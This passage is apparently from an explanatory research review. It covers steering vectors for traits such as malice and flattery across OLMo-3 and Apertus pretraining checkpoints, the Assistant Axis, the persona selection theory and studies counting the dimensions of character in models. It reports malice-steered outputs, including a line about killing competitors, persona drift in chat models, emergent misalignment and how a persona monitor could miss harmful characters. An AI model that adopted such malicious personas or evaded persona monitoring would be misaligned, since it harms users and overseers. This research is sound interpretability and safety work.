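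These conversations resemble the mystical prose that models produced when Lu and colleagues steered them far from the Assistant, and they often begin with the kind of talk about AI and experience that causes drift. The resemblance could be superficial, because a judge assigned the stages by reading the text. Projecting the activations from Qwen3 235B's answers at each stage onto its own Assistant Axis would show whether they move away from the Assistant as the messages turn spiritual.

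## Do these directions come from pretraining or from assistant training?

Most of the directions described so far came from finished chat models, so assistant training may have created them. To find out, Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for the directions in checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. They used 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, most of them from early in the run, covering 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens of text. They then did the same with 15 checkpoints of Apertus-8B, a multilingual model, covering 210 billion to 15 trillion tokens.

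They extracted vectors for malice, flattery, impoliteness and humour at each checkpoint, using the sketches of Alex described earlier. They added each vector to the same checkpoint while it completed 20 neutral prompts, ten times each, and a judge scored how much the trait had increased.

### When each trait appears

After 4.2 billion tokens, OLMo-3 could not yet write coherent text. After 8.4 billion it could continue a sketch of the malicious Alex coherently, but its Alex did nothing malicious. After 12.6 billion tokens, about 0.2 percent of the way through pretraining, the method produced working vectors for every trait except humour. The table gives the rise in each trait's score, in points out of 100, at six of the checkpoints:

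| Tokens read | Malice | Flattery | Impoliteness | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 billion | 9.7 | 12.1 | 16.9 | no vector |
| 29.4 billion | 20.4 | 17.5 | 11.8 | 2.0 |
| 210 billion | 17.8 | 7.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| 415 billion | 15.6 | 42.5 | 27.1 | 4.7 |
| 2.97 trillion | 17.6 | 13.6 | 25.4 | 8.2 |
| 6.08 trillion | 16.5 | 16.2 | 38.1 | 5.3 |

The directions may have existed even earlier, because the method can't find one until the model writes well enough to show the trait. The effect for malice reached its full size by about 29 billion tokens and then stayed between 10 and 20 points, while the effect for impoliteness kept growing. The flattery figures vary too much to show much about any trend, as expected with only 20 test prompts.

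Moskvoretskii and colleagues think that traits appear earlier when they are simpler and more common in the training text. By their account, malice is common online and easy to imitate, while humour takes more skill, but they didn't measure how often either occurs in the text. They also steered less strongly along the humour vector (0.3 of the average activation length, compared with 0.5 for the other traits), which may partly explain its weaker effect.

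Sample answers from the 21-billion-token checkpoint show the effect such an early direction can have. Asked how Alex would deal with business competitors, the unsteered model wrote that he would make things nobody else could produce. With the malice vector added, it wrote that the only way to get rid of them was to kill them.

The flattery sample is less convincing. When asked how Alex would assess an overoptimistic plan, the steered model wrote that he "would have been told that he had the greatest potential for achievement". Here Alex receives the flattery, yet the judge gave the sample 77 out of 100. The early flattery vector may have made the text more positive in general without making Alex a flatterer.

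In Apertus, the vectors for malice and impoliteness already worked at the first available checkpoint, 1.4 percent of the way through pretraining, and the flattery vector had a clear effect from 630 billion tokens onward. Without earlier checkpoints, Apertus can't be used to confirm that the directions form as early as they do in OLMo-3.

### The same trait in a changing direction

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining refines a direction without replacing it. The earliest OLMo-3 vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining. That is far above chance, but the early and late vectors share only about 9 percent of their variance. The cosine rose steadily as pretraining continued. Neighbouring checkpoints had similar vectors throughout, and the largest changes came early.

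These figures suggest that each vector turned gradually, and far enough that the early and late versions are only loosely the same direction. Some of the difference is probably extraction noise, since even the three malice vectors from the end of pretraining differed a good deal from one another.

The researchers also drew a two-dimensional map that preserves the distances between vectors as well as possible. The vectors for malice and impoliteness moved along parallel paths, which they take as a hint that the model represents the two traits together. The flattery vector stayed close to where it started.

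### Four kinds of malice

A direction can also keep its name while the behaviour behind it changes. To check for this, Moskvoretskii and colleagues had a language model sort the malicious answers behind each vector into four kinds proposed by the psychologist Roy Baumeister:

- **Instrumental evil** is harm as a means to something else, such as keeping the cash from a neighbour's lost wallet.
- **Threatened egotism** is an attack on someone who has challenged or insulted the attacker.
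- **Idealism** is harm that the person believes a moral cause justifies.
- **Sadism** is harm for pleasure.

Threatened egotism and idealism were rare at every checkpoint. Sadism became more common early in OLMo-3's pretraining and also grew in Apertus. The researchers conclude that the model learns sadism as it trains on more text.

The prompts are another possible explanation. The sketch of the malicious Alex describes him as finding "a deep, unsettling satisfaction in the pain he orchestrates", which is close to a definition of sadism. A model that got better at following the sketch would write more sadistic answers even if its representation of malice had not changed. Moskvoretskii and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts partly determine the mix.

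The sorting is also uncertain for the rarer kinds. When people labelled a small sample, the model matched their labels on all six cases of sadism but missed three of the seven cases of idealism and four of the thirteen cases of instrumental evil. The sample had only two cases of threatened egotism.

How the researchers extracted a vector affected which kind of malice it produced. At the end of OLMo-3's pretraining, instrumental evil was the most common kind with every vector, but the vector from sketches produced more threatened egotism, while the vector from dialogues produced more idealism and very little sadism. In Apertus, the dialogue vector instead made sadism more pronounced. So a given format doesn't reliably bring out one kind of malice, and two researchers who both report a "malice direction" may be steering towards different kinds.

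They also sorted flattery into validating someone's emotions, accepting a doubtful premise, and being too indirect to address a problem. Indirectness declined steadily during OLMo-3's pretraining but not during Apertus's.

### Steering the chat model with base-model vectors

If assistant training keeps the directions from pretraining, adding a base-model vector to the finished chat model should bring out the same trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could test this stage by stage because OLMo-3's developers released the model after each stage of post-training: fine-tuning on examples, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. The first three columns of figures give the effect of the vector from the end of pretraining, and the last gives the effect of a vector extracted from the final chat model.

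| Trait | After fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | Final chat model | Final chat model, own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malice | 24.0 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 19.4 |
| Impoliteness | 20.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 20.6 |
| Flattery | 9.8 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 20.1 |
| Humour | 6.4 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 8.6 |

The base-model vectors still worked in the chat model, though none worked as well as the chat model's own. Preference optimisation roughly halved the effect for malice, impoliteness and humour, and the last stage changed little except for humour. Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe pretraining as setting the persona and post-training as adjusting its strength.

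For malice that is a fair description, since the base-model vector had 58 percent of the effect of the chat model's own. For flattery it had 35 percent, and for humour 13 percent. Assistant training may have built much of what the chat model's flattery and humour vectors contain. The gap could also come from the prompts, if the researchers extracted or tested the chat model's own vectors in a different format. (For impoliteness, they also used different layers and strengths, so those two figures aren't comparable.)

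The vectors from early in pretraining did much worse. Moskvoretskii and colleagues report that they remain effective in the post-trained model, but the malice vector from 12.6 billion tokens raised the final chat model's score by only 0.09 points, which is statistically significant but too small to notice in the text. No malice vector from the first 1.25 trillion tokens raised the score by more than about 5 points, and the impoliteness vectors had no detectable effect until about halfway through pretraining. Flattery was the exception. Its earliest vector raised the score by 4.7 points, compared with 7.1 for the last.

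An early vector might fail because it points only partly towards the final direction. With a cosine of 0.3, it would provide about 30 percent of the push, or roughly 3 points of malice if the effect were proportional. The measured effect was much smaller, possibly because the chat model's training against harmful answers cancels small pushes, so that malice appears only above some threshold.

The researchers also say that fine-tuning on examples suppressed impoliteness, because a vector extracted from the fine-tuned model raised its impoliteness score by only 2.5 points. But the base-model vector, applied at a later layer and a greater strength, raised the same model's score by 20 points, so the model could evidently still be rude. Its responses may have been too polite to provide good examples for the extraction, or the first test may have used the wrong layer.

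In Apertus, unlike the other model, malice hardly transferred to the chat model, even though it is the trait with the clearest origin in pretraining. The final base model's malice vector raised malice in the chat model by only 4.5 points, while its flattery and impoliteness vectors raised those traits by 29.8 and 28.7 points. No malice vector from any checkpoint raised malice by more than 9.2 points.

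### Gemma before and after assistant training

These experiments cover four traits, none typical of the Assistant. Lu and colleagues asked whether the wider map of characters also exists before assistant training. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 27B, both of which Google has released. They gave the base model the answers the chat model had written in its various roles, recorded the base model's activations, and repeated the principal component analysis.

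The first three components had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with their counterparts in the chat model. The chat model's default answers again fell at one end of the first component. For every role, the two models' vectors had a cosine above 0.99. Lu and colleagues conclude that the chat model probably inherits these axes from pretraining.

However, both models processed the same text, which the chat model had written. A ghost's answers use different words from a consultant's, and any capable language model would represent that difference. The base model may therefore have matched the chat model partly because it was processing the chat model's portrayal of a ghost. This comparison can't show which characters the base model would have produced by itself, or whether it would have arranged them the same way.

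The figure of 0.99 is the weakest part of the evidence. Raw averages include whatever all the answers have in common, which is why even the averages for malicious and harmless answers had a cosine of 0.98 in the toy example. Lu and colleagues don't say whether they subtracted this common part before comparing the role vectors. They also don't report the cosines between different roles, which would show how high a cosine to expect as a baseline.

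The components are better evidence because the analysis removes the common part, but a cosine of 0.93 still leaves room for differences. For each of the three components, Lu and colleagues list the ten most extreme roles in each model, and the models share only three of the ten. On the first component, the shared roles are the bohemian, the bard and the engineer.

A stricter test would have the base model write its own answers in character, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues did with Alex. Their early vectors did not rely on a chat model's text, although another language model wrote the sketches.

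### What the Assistant Axis does to a base model

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the Assistant Axis means anything to a model that has never been an assistant. They took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the corresponding base models. (Llama 3.1 is the model whose first component did not pick out the Assistant, so the axis was the only usable direction there.)

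The researchers gave each base model five sentence openings to complete. Three were about purpose, such as "My job is to", and two were about traits, such as "I would describe myself as". They generated 400 completions for each opening at each steering strength. Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarised each completion in a few words and then sorted it into categories the researchers had drawn up from the summaries.

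Steering towards the Assistant made both models describe themselves more often as supportive professionals such as therapists and consultants. Completions about a spiritual or religious purpose became much less common. This fits the behavior of chat models at the other end of the axis, where they drift into mystical prose.

In the completions about traits, both models mentioned agreeable qualities such as kindness and helpfulness more often. Gemma's speakers also became less extraverted and less neurotic, with fewer mentions of being outgoing or anxious, while Llama's became less open, with fewer mentions of being creative or curious. So the two axes have helpfulness in common but differ in other traits.

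Lu and colleagues infer that the axis starts out as a direction towards helpful human characters, and that post-training later adds other associations, such as being an AI. Their evidence is stronger than the Gemma comparison because the base models wrote the text themselves. A control using random directions of the same length would make it stronger still. If those directions also replaced spiritual healers with consultants, the change would reflect what base models write when disturbed, rather than anything specific to the axis.

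The therapists are a little surprising, since therapy-like conversations are among those that move chat models away from the Assistant. The difference may be that a base model completing "My job is to" as a therapist describes a professional with a task, while a chat model talking to a distressed user may respond as a friend would. Llama did grow close to the user in the case that went badly.

### The persona selection model

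In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer a theory that would explain these results. The theory, which Beckmann and Butlin also describe, is that a language model learns many characters in pretraining, and post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this theory, talking to a chatbot is something like talking to a character in a story that the language model is writing. They compare the language model to an actor or author with a vast repertoire. Lindsey also worked on the Assistant Axis paper, which provides some of the evidence for the theory.

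Part of the theory's appeal is that it explains human-like behaviour that nobody trained for. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *The persona selection model*, describes an occasion when Claude promised Anthropic's staff that it would bring them snacks in person, wearing a blazer and tie. A character assembled from human ones might well make such a promise.

The theory makes three predictions about the experiments above, and they hold up unevenly:

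| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Trait directions exist before assistant training | Yes, in both base models, though humour was weak in OLMo-3 |
| Assistant training makes a trait harder or easier to bring out but keeps its direction | Mostly yes for malice in OLMo-3, doubtful for flattery and humour |
| The Assistant's position among characters already means something in a base model | Yes, as a helpful human professional |

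Other explanations also fit these successes, though. A model that predicts text has to keep track of what kind of person is writing, because a cruel writer and a kind one will choose different next words. It would need directions for malice and helpfulness even if its later behaviour as a chatbot had nothing to do with playing a character, and post-training could reuse those directions to produce that behaviour.

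The word "refines" also makes the theory hard to refute, because any direction that a chat model has and its base model lacks can be explained as post-training refining the character. The theory would be seriously undermined only if post-training routinely produced strong new traits with no trace in the base model. Flattery and humour in OLMo-3 come closest to that. To settle whether they are such cases, researchers would need to extract the vectors for both traits from the base and chat models with identical prompts and publish the cosines between the base and chat versions.

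A different kind of failure would be behaviour that doesn't fit any character. *The persona selection model* leaves open whether models will stay persona-like as developers use more reinforcement learning, and how anyone would notice if goal-directed behaviour arose outside the persona. One reader of the post pointed to the scenario *AI 2027*, in which reinforcement learning begins to reshape the model once it uses more computing power than pretraining. Reinforcement learning had only a small effect on the malice, flattery and impoliteness vectors in OLMo-3, but this is little evidence about the scenario, which involves far more reinforcement learning.

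If the Assistant is a character, as the theory holds, then training on one of its habits should change other habits that usually go with it in people, as happens in emergent misalignment. The reuse of directions alone would not predict this. The theory has more trouble explaining the variation between languages. Yoo and colleagues found that the default answers lay further from the Assistant in every other language they tested than in English, whereas a single chosen character should be much the same in all of them. A defender could reply that post-training happens mostly in English and fixes the character less firmly in other languages, which would fit Lu and colleagues' view that post-training only loosely tethers a model to the Assistant.

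The most direct test would be to give two models the same post-training but add stories about admirable AI characters to the pretraining data of only one. Any lasting difference between their Assistants would then have to come from pretraining. Marks and colleagues recommend adding such stories to the training data so that post-training has a better character to draw on. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest filtering the data early in pretraining, while the directions are forming.

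## How many dimensions does character need?

The Assistant Axis measures how far a model has moved from its default, but the angel and the demon have nearly the same value on it, so telling them apart requires at least one more number. Lu and colleagues estimated how many numbers are needed to describe a character by counting the principal components required to explain 70 percent of the variance among the role vectors. They then did the same with the vectors for their 240 traits.

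| Model | Components for 70 percent of the variance among roles | Components for 70 percent of the variance among traits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19 | 7 |

The counts are small compared with the thousands of entries in each role vector and the 377 or more role vectors from each model. According to Beckmann and Butlin, an intermediate count matters because one dimension could not capture the differences between characters, and a space as large as the residual stream would have no compact set of features organising them.

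Llama's 19 components don't necessarily mean that it can play a wider range of characters than Gemma. Some of the gap may come from half-played roles, in which the model still called itself an AI. These roles produced at least 39 percent of Gemma's vectors, 41 percent of Qwen's and 27 percent of Llama's. A large group of such vectors adds variance along one direction, from AI to character, so fewer components are needed to reach 70 percent of the variance. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen has about as many half-played vectors as Gemma but needs twice as many components.

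Traits need fewer components than roles in Qwen and Llama, perhaps because the subtraction that produces a trait vector cancels most of the subject matter. A role vector keeps the character's subject matter, such as a chef's talk of food. The first component of trait space resembles that of role space. It runs from traits like conscientious, methodical and calm to traits like flippant, mercurial and bitter.

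### The second and third components

The first component is nearly the same in all three models, but the later ones differ more:

| Model | Second component | Third component |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | From swarm, hive and egregore to procrastinator, amateur and teenager | From caregiver, counselor and healer to hacker, spy and saboteur |
| Llama 3.3 70B | From avatar, swarm and hive to teenager, amateur and fool | From idealist, survivor and altruist to robot, mathematician and virus |
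| Gemma 2 27B | From chef, bartender and podcaster to theorist, perfectionist and summarizer | From archaeologist, collector and composer to teacher, tutor and instructor |

In Qwen and Llama, the second component runs from collective minds to ordinary individuals, and the roles fall in a similar order along it in both models, with a correlation of 0.89. Gemma's second component seems to run from informal to systematic roles, and its correlation with the other two models' second components is below 0.61. The third components of Qwen and Llama correlate at only 0.56, and Gemma's is almost unrelated to either.

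Lu and colleagues named these components by looking at which roles lay at the ends, and they put a question mark after all three labels for the third component. They acknowledge that a rigorous interpretation would need steering experiments. Their label for Qwen's third component, "empathetic to blunt", is therefore a guess about what caregivers share and hackers lack.

Of Qwen's three leading components, the third comes closest to separating characters who help from characters who harm, because the hacker, spy, saboteur and smuggler are at its far end. A monitor that kept only the first component would discard the third. But the robot is at the same end, which suggests that the component captures a cold or technical manner as much as bad intentions. Llama's third component isn't similar, so a researcher couldn't assume that the third component separates the same characters in another model.

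### How much of an ordinary chat is character?

Lu and colleagues also tested these components on conversations where nobody asked the model to play a part. They recorded the models' activations for 18,777 answers to messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. The components of persona space explained 19.4 to 33.6 percent of the variance in these activations, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the answers.

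A fifth to a third of the variance is a lot for 19 directions out of several thousand, which would account for less than 1 percent if activations varied equally in every direction. But activations don't vary equally, and some of the variance along these components may have little to do with character. Writing a poem differs from fixing a spreadsheet formula in much the same way that a bard differs from an analyst, so activations from the two tasks would lie far apart on the first component even if the same Assistant did both.

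### Two dimensions that people also use

To find out whether the components mean anything, researchers need an outside standard to compare them with. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) used people's impressions of fictional characters. About 3.4 million volunteers on a public website had given 77 million ratings of characters such as Hermione Granger, on scales such as cowardly to brave. Two scales count as related if characters who score high on one tend to score high (or low) on the other.

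They then extracted a vector for each scale from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A typical prompt told the model that it was Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, "known for being cunning", and described a situation that called for a decision. Each end of a scale had 150 answers, three for each combination of five characters and ten situations. The usual filtering and subtraction gave vectors for 385 scales.

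For each of the 73,920 pairs of scales, Geng and colleagues had one correlation from people's ratings and one from the model's vectors. The two sets of numbers correlated at 0.765. When they removed pairs within clusters of near-synonyms, which any competent language model would match, the correlation was still 0.708.

The prompts probably created some of this agreement. For each end of a scale, the researchers chose the five characters whom volunteers had rated most extreme on it. If Baelish is both cunning and cold, a model playing him to show cunning will also sound cold, and the vectors for the two traits will overlap for the same reason that their ratings do. As a control, Geng and colleagues also used prompts that named only the trait. On 220 scales for which every prompting method worked, these gave a correlation of 0.635, compared with 0.775 for prompts with the characters' names,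 so most of the agreement remained without the names.

Principal component analysis of the 385 vectors gave two large components. One accounts for 37 percent of the variance and concerns intellect, with scales such as knowledgeable to ignorant and vague to precise. The other accounts for 22 percent and concerns warmth, with scales such as friendly to unfriendly and forgiving to vengeful. In 1968, Rosenberg, Nelson and Vivekananthan mapped people's judgments of how similar trait words are and found a social and an intellectual axis, each running from good to bad.

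Malice and fabrication seem to fall on different axes of this map. The main scales on the social component include cruel versus kind, and those on the intellectual component include factual versus exaggerating. This is some evidence that the two faults are separate in this model, although exaggerating isn't the same as making up a reference, and a scale can lie partly along both components. The intellectual component also looks similar to the first component that Lu and colleagues found, which runs from careful professionals to theatrical characters. Checking whether they match would require computing both in the same model.

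The vectors also work on text that the model did not write. Geng and colleagues ran the model on quotations from 256 characters not used to extract the vectors and compared the projections with the volunteers' ratings. Across all 385 scales, the correlation for a typical character was 0.33. On the 195 scales where the model and people agreed best, it was 0.77 for Michael Corleone of *The Godfather* but negative for 7 percent of characters. Little John scored as cold and self-interested because he speaks bluntly, while people rated him as a warm companion. So the projections reflect how a character talks, which can differ from what the character is like.

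Geng and colleagues did not steer with the vectors, so their result concerns the layout of the space, not how the model uses it. They also tested only one model.

### One factor, two, five or six

Psychologists haven't settled on a number of dimensions for human character either. They began in the 1930s with an inventory of about 18,000 trait terms and spent half a century reducing it to the Big Five. Studies across languages produced the six-trait HEXACO model. Research on how people form impressions of one another usually finds two dimensions, warmth and competence. Geng and colleagues regard the Big Five and the two-dimensional map as different levels of organisation.

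The Big Five also correlate with one another in people, and some psychologists group them into a "Big Two" of stability (agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability) and plasticity (extraversion and openness). Others propose a single general factor of personality, with all the socially desirable traits at one end. Critics attribute much of that factor to how people fill in questionnaires. Someone who describes himself favourably on one trait tends to do so on the others, which would make unrelated traits correlate.

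The dispute has a close parallel in models. In the Big Five matrix that Bhandari and colleagues published, reversing neuroticism made every cosine positive. A single direction then accounts for about 52 percent of the total squared length of the five vectors, and all five point the same way along it, as a general factor would require. Subtracting the average of the five vectors, as principal component analysis normally does, removes most of what they share. The leading component then accounts for about 44 percent of the remainder, and it sets extraversion and openness against conscientiousness and, less strongly, agreeableness. That looks like plasticity against stability. So one matrix can support a general factor or the Big Two, depending on a subtraction. (With only five vectors, the subtraction also exaggerates the opposition between the two groups.)

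Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) reached a different answer in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* by steering 14 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters along Big Five directions and measuring their behaviour. They built each direction from 1,000 short first-person statements, half expressing the trait and half its opposite. They tested the models with a standard questionnaire and with situations such as seeing children throw rocks at a dog that can't get away. Steering one trait also changed others, but the correlations between traits did not fit stability and plasticity. They suggest that models may organise personality differently from people. However, the side effects of steering also depend on the later layers, so the result doesn't rule out a human-like arrangement of traits in the activations.

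### Why the count depends on the method

Four components, 19 components and two dominant dimensions are all answers to slightly different questions. The simplest difference is the cut-off. Here are two invented models, each with its variance divided among principal components:

| | Share of variance per component (percent) | Needed for 70 percent | Needed for 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40, 20, 12, 8, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 7 |
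| Model B | 30, 25, 16, then 29 components of 1 each | 3 | 22 |

Explaining 70 percent of the variance takes three dimensions in both models. Explaining 90 percent takes three times as many in model B as in model A, because much of model B's variance is spread across many small components.

The vectors that Geng and colleagues extracted also have a long tail. The two main components account for 59 percent of the variance and the third for less than 10 percent, so reaching 70 percent takes at least four components, and reaching 90 percent takes 21. They also report the participation ratio, which needs no cut-off. It is the square of the sum of the components' variances, divided by the sum of the squared variances. It would be 1 if one component held all the variance and 10 if ten components shared it equally. The ratio for their vectors is 5.16, and the ratios for the invented models are 4.4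 and 5.5. Depending on the measure, the 385 vectors could therefore have two, at least four, about five or 21 dimensions.

Some of the tail is probably noise. When Geng and colleagues extracted the same trait from different pairs of characters, the resulting vectors had a median correlation of only 0.595. Averaging over the pairs removes some of that variation, but the rest adds small components unrelated to character.

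The choice of roles or traits also affects the number of dimensions. About a fifth of the pairs of scales in the Geng study fell within clusters of near-synonyms. Each extra synonym for "knowledgeable" adds variance along the intellectual component, so the 37 percent depends partly on how many such scales volunteers contributed. Similarly, Lu and colleagues could have raised the variance of their second component by adding more hive minds to the 275 roles.

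Centring can change the number of dimensions more drastically. If Lu and colleagues had not first subtracted the mean of the role vectors, they would probably have found one very large component that represented only the fact that the model was writing an answer.

The prompts determine which traits enter the analysis. In the Geng study, prompts that named only a trait yielded vectors for 63 percent of the scales, compared with 96 percent for prompts that also named a character. The losses were worst among the traits most relevant to safety. Of the 54 scales with a clearly harmful end, the trait-only prompts failed to elicit that end for 18, because the model declined to act it out. A character space mapped with those prompts would be missing many harmful characters.

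Even in a complete map, a dangerous trait can be one of the small components. Suppose that 11 of 275 roles are malicious, and that malice shifts a role's vector by a fixed distance along some direction. This creates a variance of 0.04 × 0.96, or about 0.038, times the square of the distance. If a harmless property, such as being human, shifts half of the roles by the same distance, its variance is 0.25 times the square. Malice would then account for only about 15 percent as much variance as the harmless property, though it shifts each affected role just as far. Counting only the components needed to explain 70 percent of the variance could therefore leave malice out.

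### Can single traits account for combinations?

If character space has only a few basic directions, a combination of two traits should lie in the plane that the two traits' directions span. The usual way to combine traits is to add their vectors and check whether the model shows both. In July 2026 Zai and colleagues worked backwards from the twelve combined directions described earlier.

For a combination such as generating ideas and checking their logic, they added each character's scores on the two dimensions, then contrasted the ten characters with the highest sums against the ten with the lowest, as they did for single dimensions. This procedure did not require the resulting direction to lie in the plane spanned by the two single directions.

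The measured remainders imply that a pair's own directions accounted for roughly 86 percent of the combined direction's squared length in Llama-3.1-8B, 88 percent in Qwen3-8B and 96 percent in Gemma-3-4B. Two unrelated directions accounted for 41, 41 and 86 percent, respectively, so most of Gemma's 96 percent has little to do with the particular pair of traits.

Zai and colleagues interpret the remainders as components that single directions miss. If so, each combination would add a little to the number of dimensions, beyond the eight at most that the single directions span. But a group of ten characters is small, and two groups chosen for the same trait would also give somewhat different directions. Extracting each combined direction twice, from different characters, would show how much of the remainder is noise.

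The fit could also be overstated, because a character with a very high sum probably scores high on both dimensions and may be among the ten chosen for each one separately. The combined and single directions would then be based on some of the same answers. Zai and colleagues also did not test whether steering with the best mixture of two single directions changes behaviour in the same way as steering with the combined direction.

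### Regions in place of axes

Beckmann and Butlin hypothesize that persona space contains stable regions, or basins of attraction, each corresponding to a coherent character. A persona pushed slightly away from the center of a basin would tend to return, like a marble rolling back to the bottom of a bowl. A count of dimensions leaves out this structure because it treats every point in the space as equally possible.

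The number of regions need not match the number of dimensions, since a plane could contain twenty regions and a 19-dimensional space only two. Beckmann and Butlin reserve the word "persona" for a stable profile that can be identified again in another conversation. By that definition, many of the characters a model can play might not be personas. They name two that seem to qualify: the helpful Assistant, which developers train to be stable, and the malicious character that appears in emergent misalignment without anyone asking for it. If a persona is a candidate for being a mind, they need a principled way to say where it begins and ends. A continuous axis doesn't provide one.

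Evidence is mixed on whether a model's character changes gradually or by crossing a boundary between regions. Blas and colleagues found that Big Five scores rose almost in proportion to steering strength, from no steering up to the strongest setting they selected. If the model had to cross a boundary, its scores should stay flat and then jump. But the scores are averages over many answers, so a smooth rise could also come from a growing share of answers making the jump. The results of Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments look more like a threshold, since GPT-4o's toxic persona feature became more active before the misalignment score rose above zero.

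The evidence from conversations is also mixed. When Qwen was playing an information broker, ordinary how-to questions brought it back to its usual range, which Lu and colleagues describe as an Assistant attractor. But a model near an attractor should resist being moved away, and the same researchers found that Qwen's position on the axis depended mainly on the user's latest message. Qwen may have returned simply because the user began asking the kind of questions an assistant answers.

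One way to distinguish the two explanations is to steer the activations away from the default by varying amounts, stop steering, and let the model continue on a neutral subject. If there are regions, the effects of small pushes should fade, and pushes beyond some distance should leave the model in another character. The text it wrote while steered would remain in its context and might keep it in that character, so the experiment would need a control in which the unsteered model reads the same text.

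### Four axes in what Claude writes

All the counts so far come from activations or from vectors extracted from them, but text can be compressed in a similar way. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) sampled 309,815 conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task, split equally across three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and 20 languages. A Claude model marked each of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, as present or absent in Claude's answers. The researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, then looked for values that tended to occur together.

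Four axes came out:

- Deference or caution: whether Claude accommodates the user or guards against risk.
- Warmth or rigor: whether it encourages the user or insists on accuracy.
- Depth or brevity: whether it explains at length or does only what the user asked.
- Candor or execution: whether it dwells on its own uncertainty or delivers a polished result.

Together the four dimensions capture 15 percent of the variation left after the controls, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. This figure isn't comparable to the 70 percent that four components reach in Gemma. Lu and colleagues averaged a role's answers over hundreds of questions before looking for components, which removes most of the variation peculiar to single answers, while Anthropic's researchers analysed single conversations with yes-or-no labels. If all 339 dimensions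 were equally important, four of them would capture only about 1 percent.

The models differ only slightly along these axes. On average, Sonnet 4.6 leans 0.14 standard deviations towards deference and Opus 4.7 leans 0.24 towards caution. If conversations follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the models were identical. Claude also varies by language, leaning most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards rigor in English and Russian.

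The Decoder reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels, so a Claude model was judging Claude models. The researchers reviewed labels by hand and tested 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but did not rule out a remaining bias between languages. The Decoder also notes that two of the four axes don't join true opposites, because the same conversation can show both depth and brevity, or both candor and execution.

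Warmth and rigor, the two ends of one axis in Claude's text, do tend to displace each other. This is where Claude's text differs most from the map drawn by Geng and colleagues, which puts warmth and precision on separate components, so a character can easily have both. The two studies used different models and methods, and they also compared different things. Geng and colleagues compared hundreds of fictional people with one another, while Anthropic's researchers compared one character's answers across conversations. A doctor can be both kinder and more exact than most people and still have to choose, in a given sentence, between comforting a patient and correcting him.
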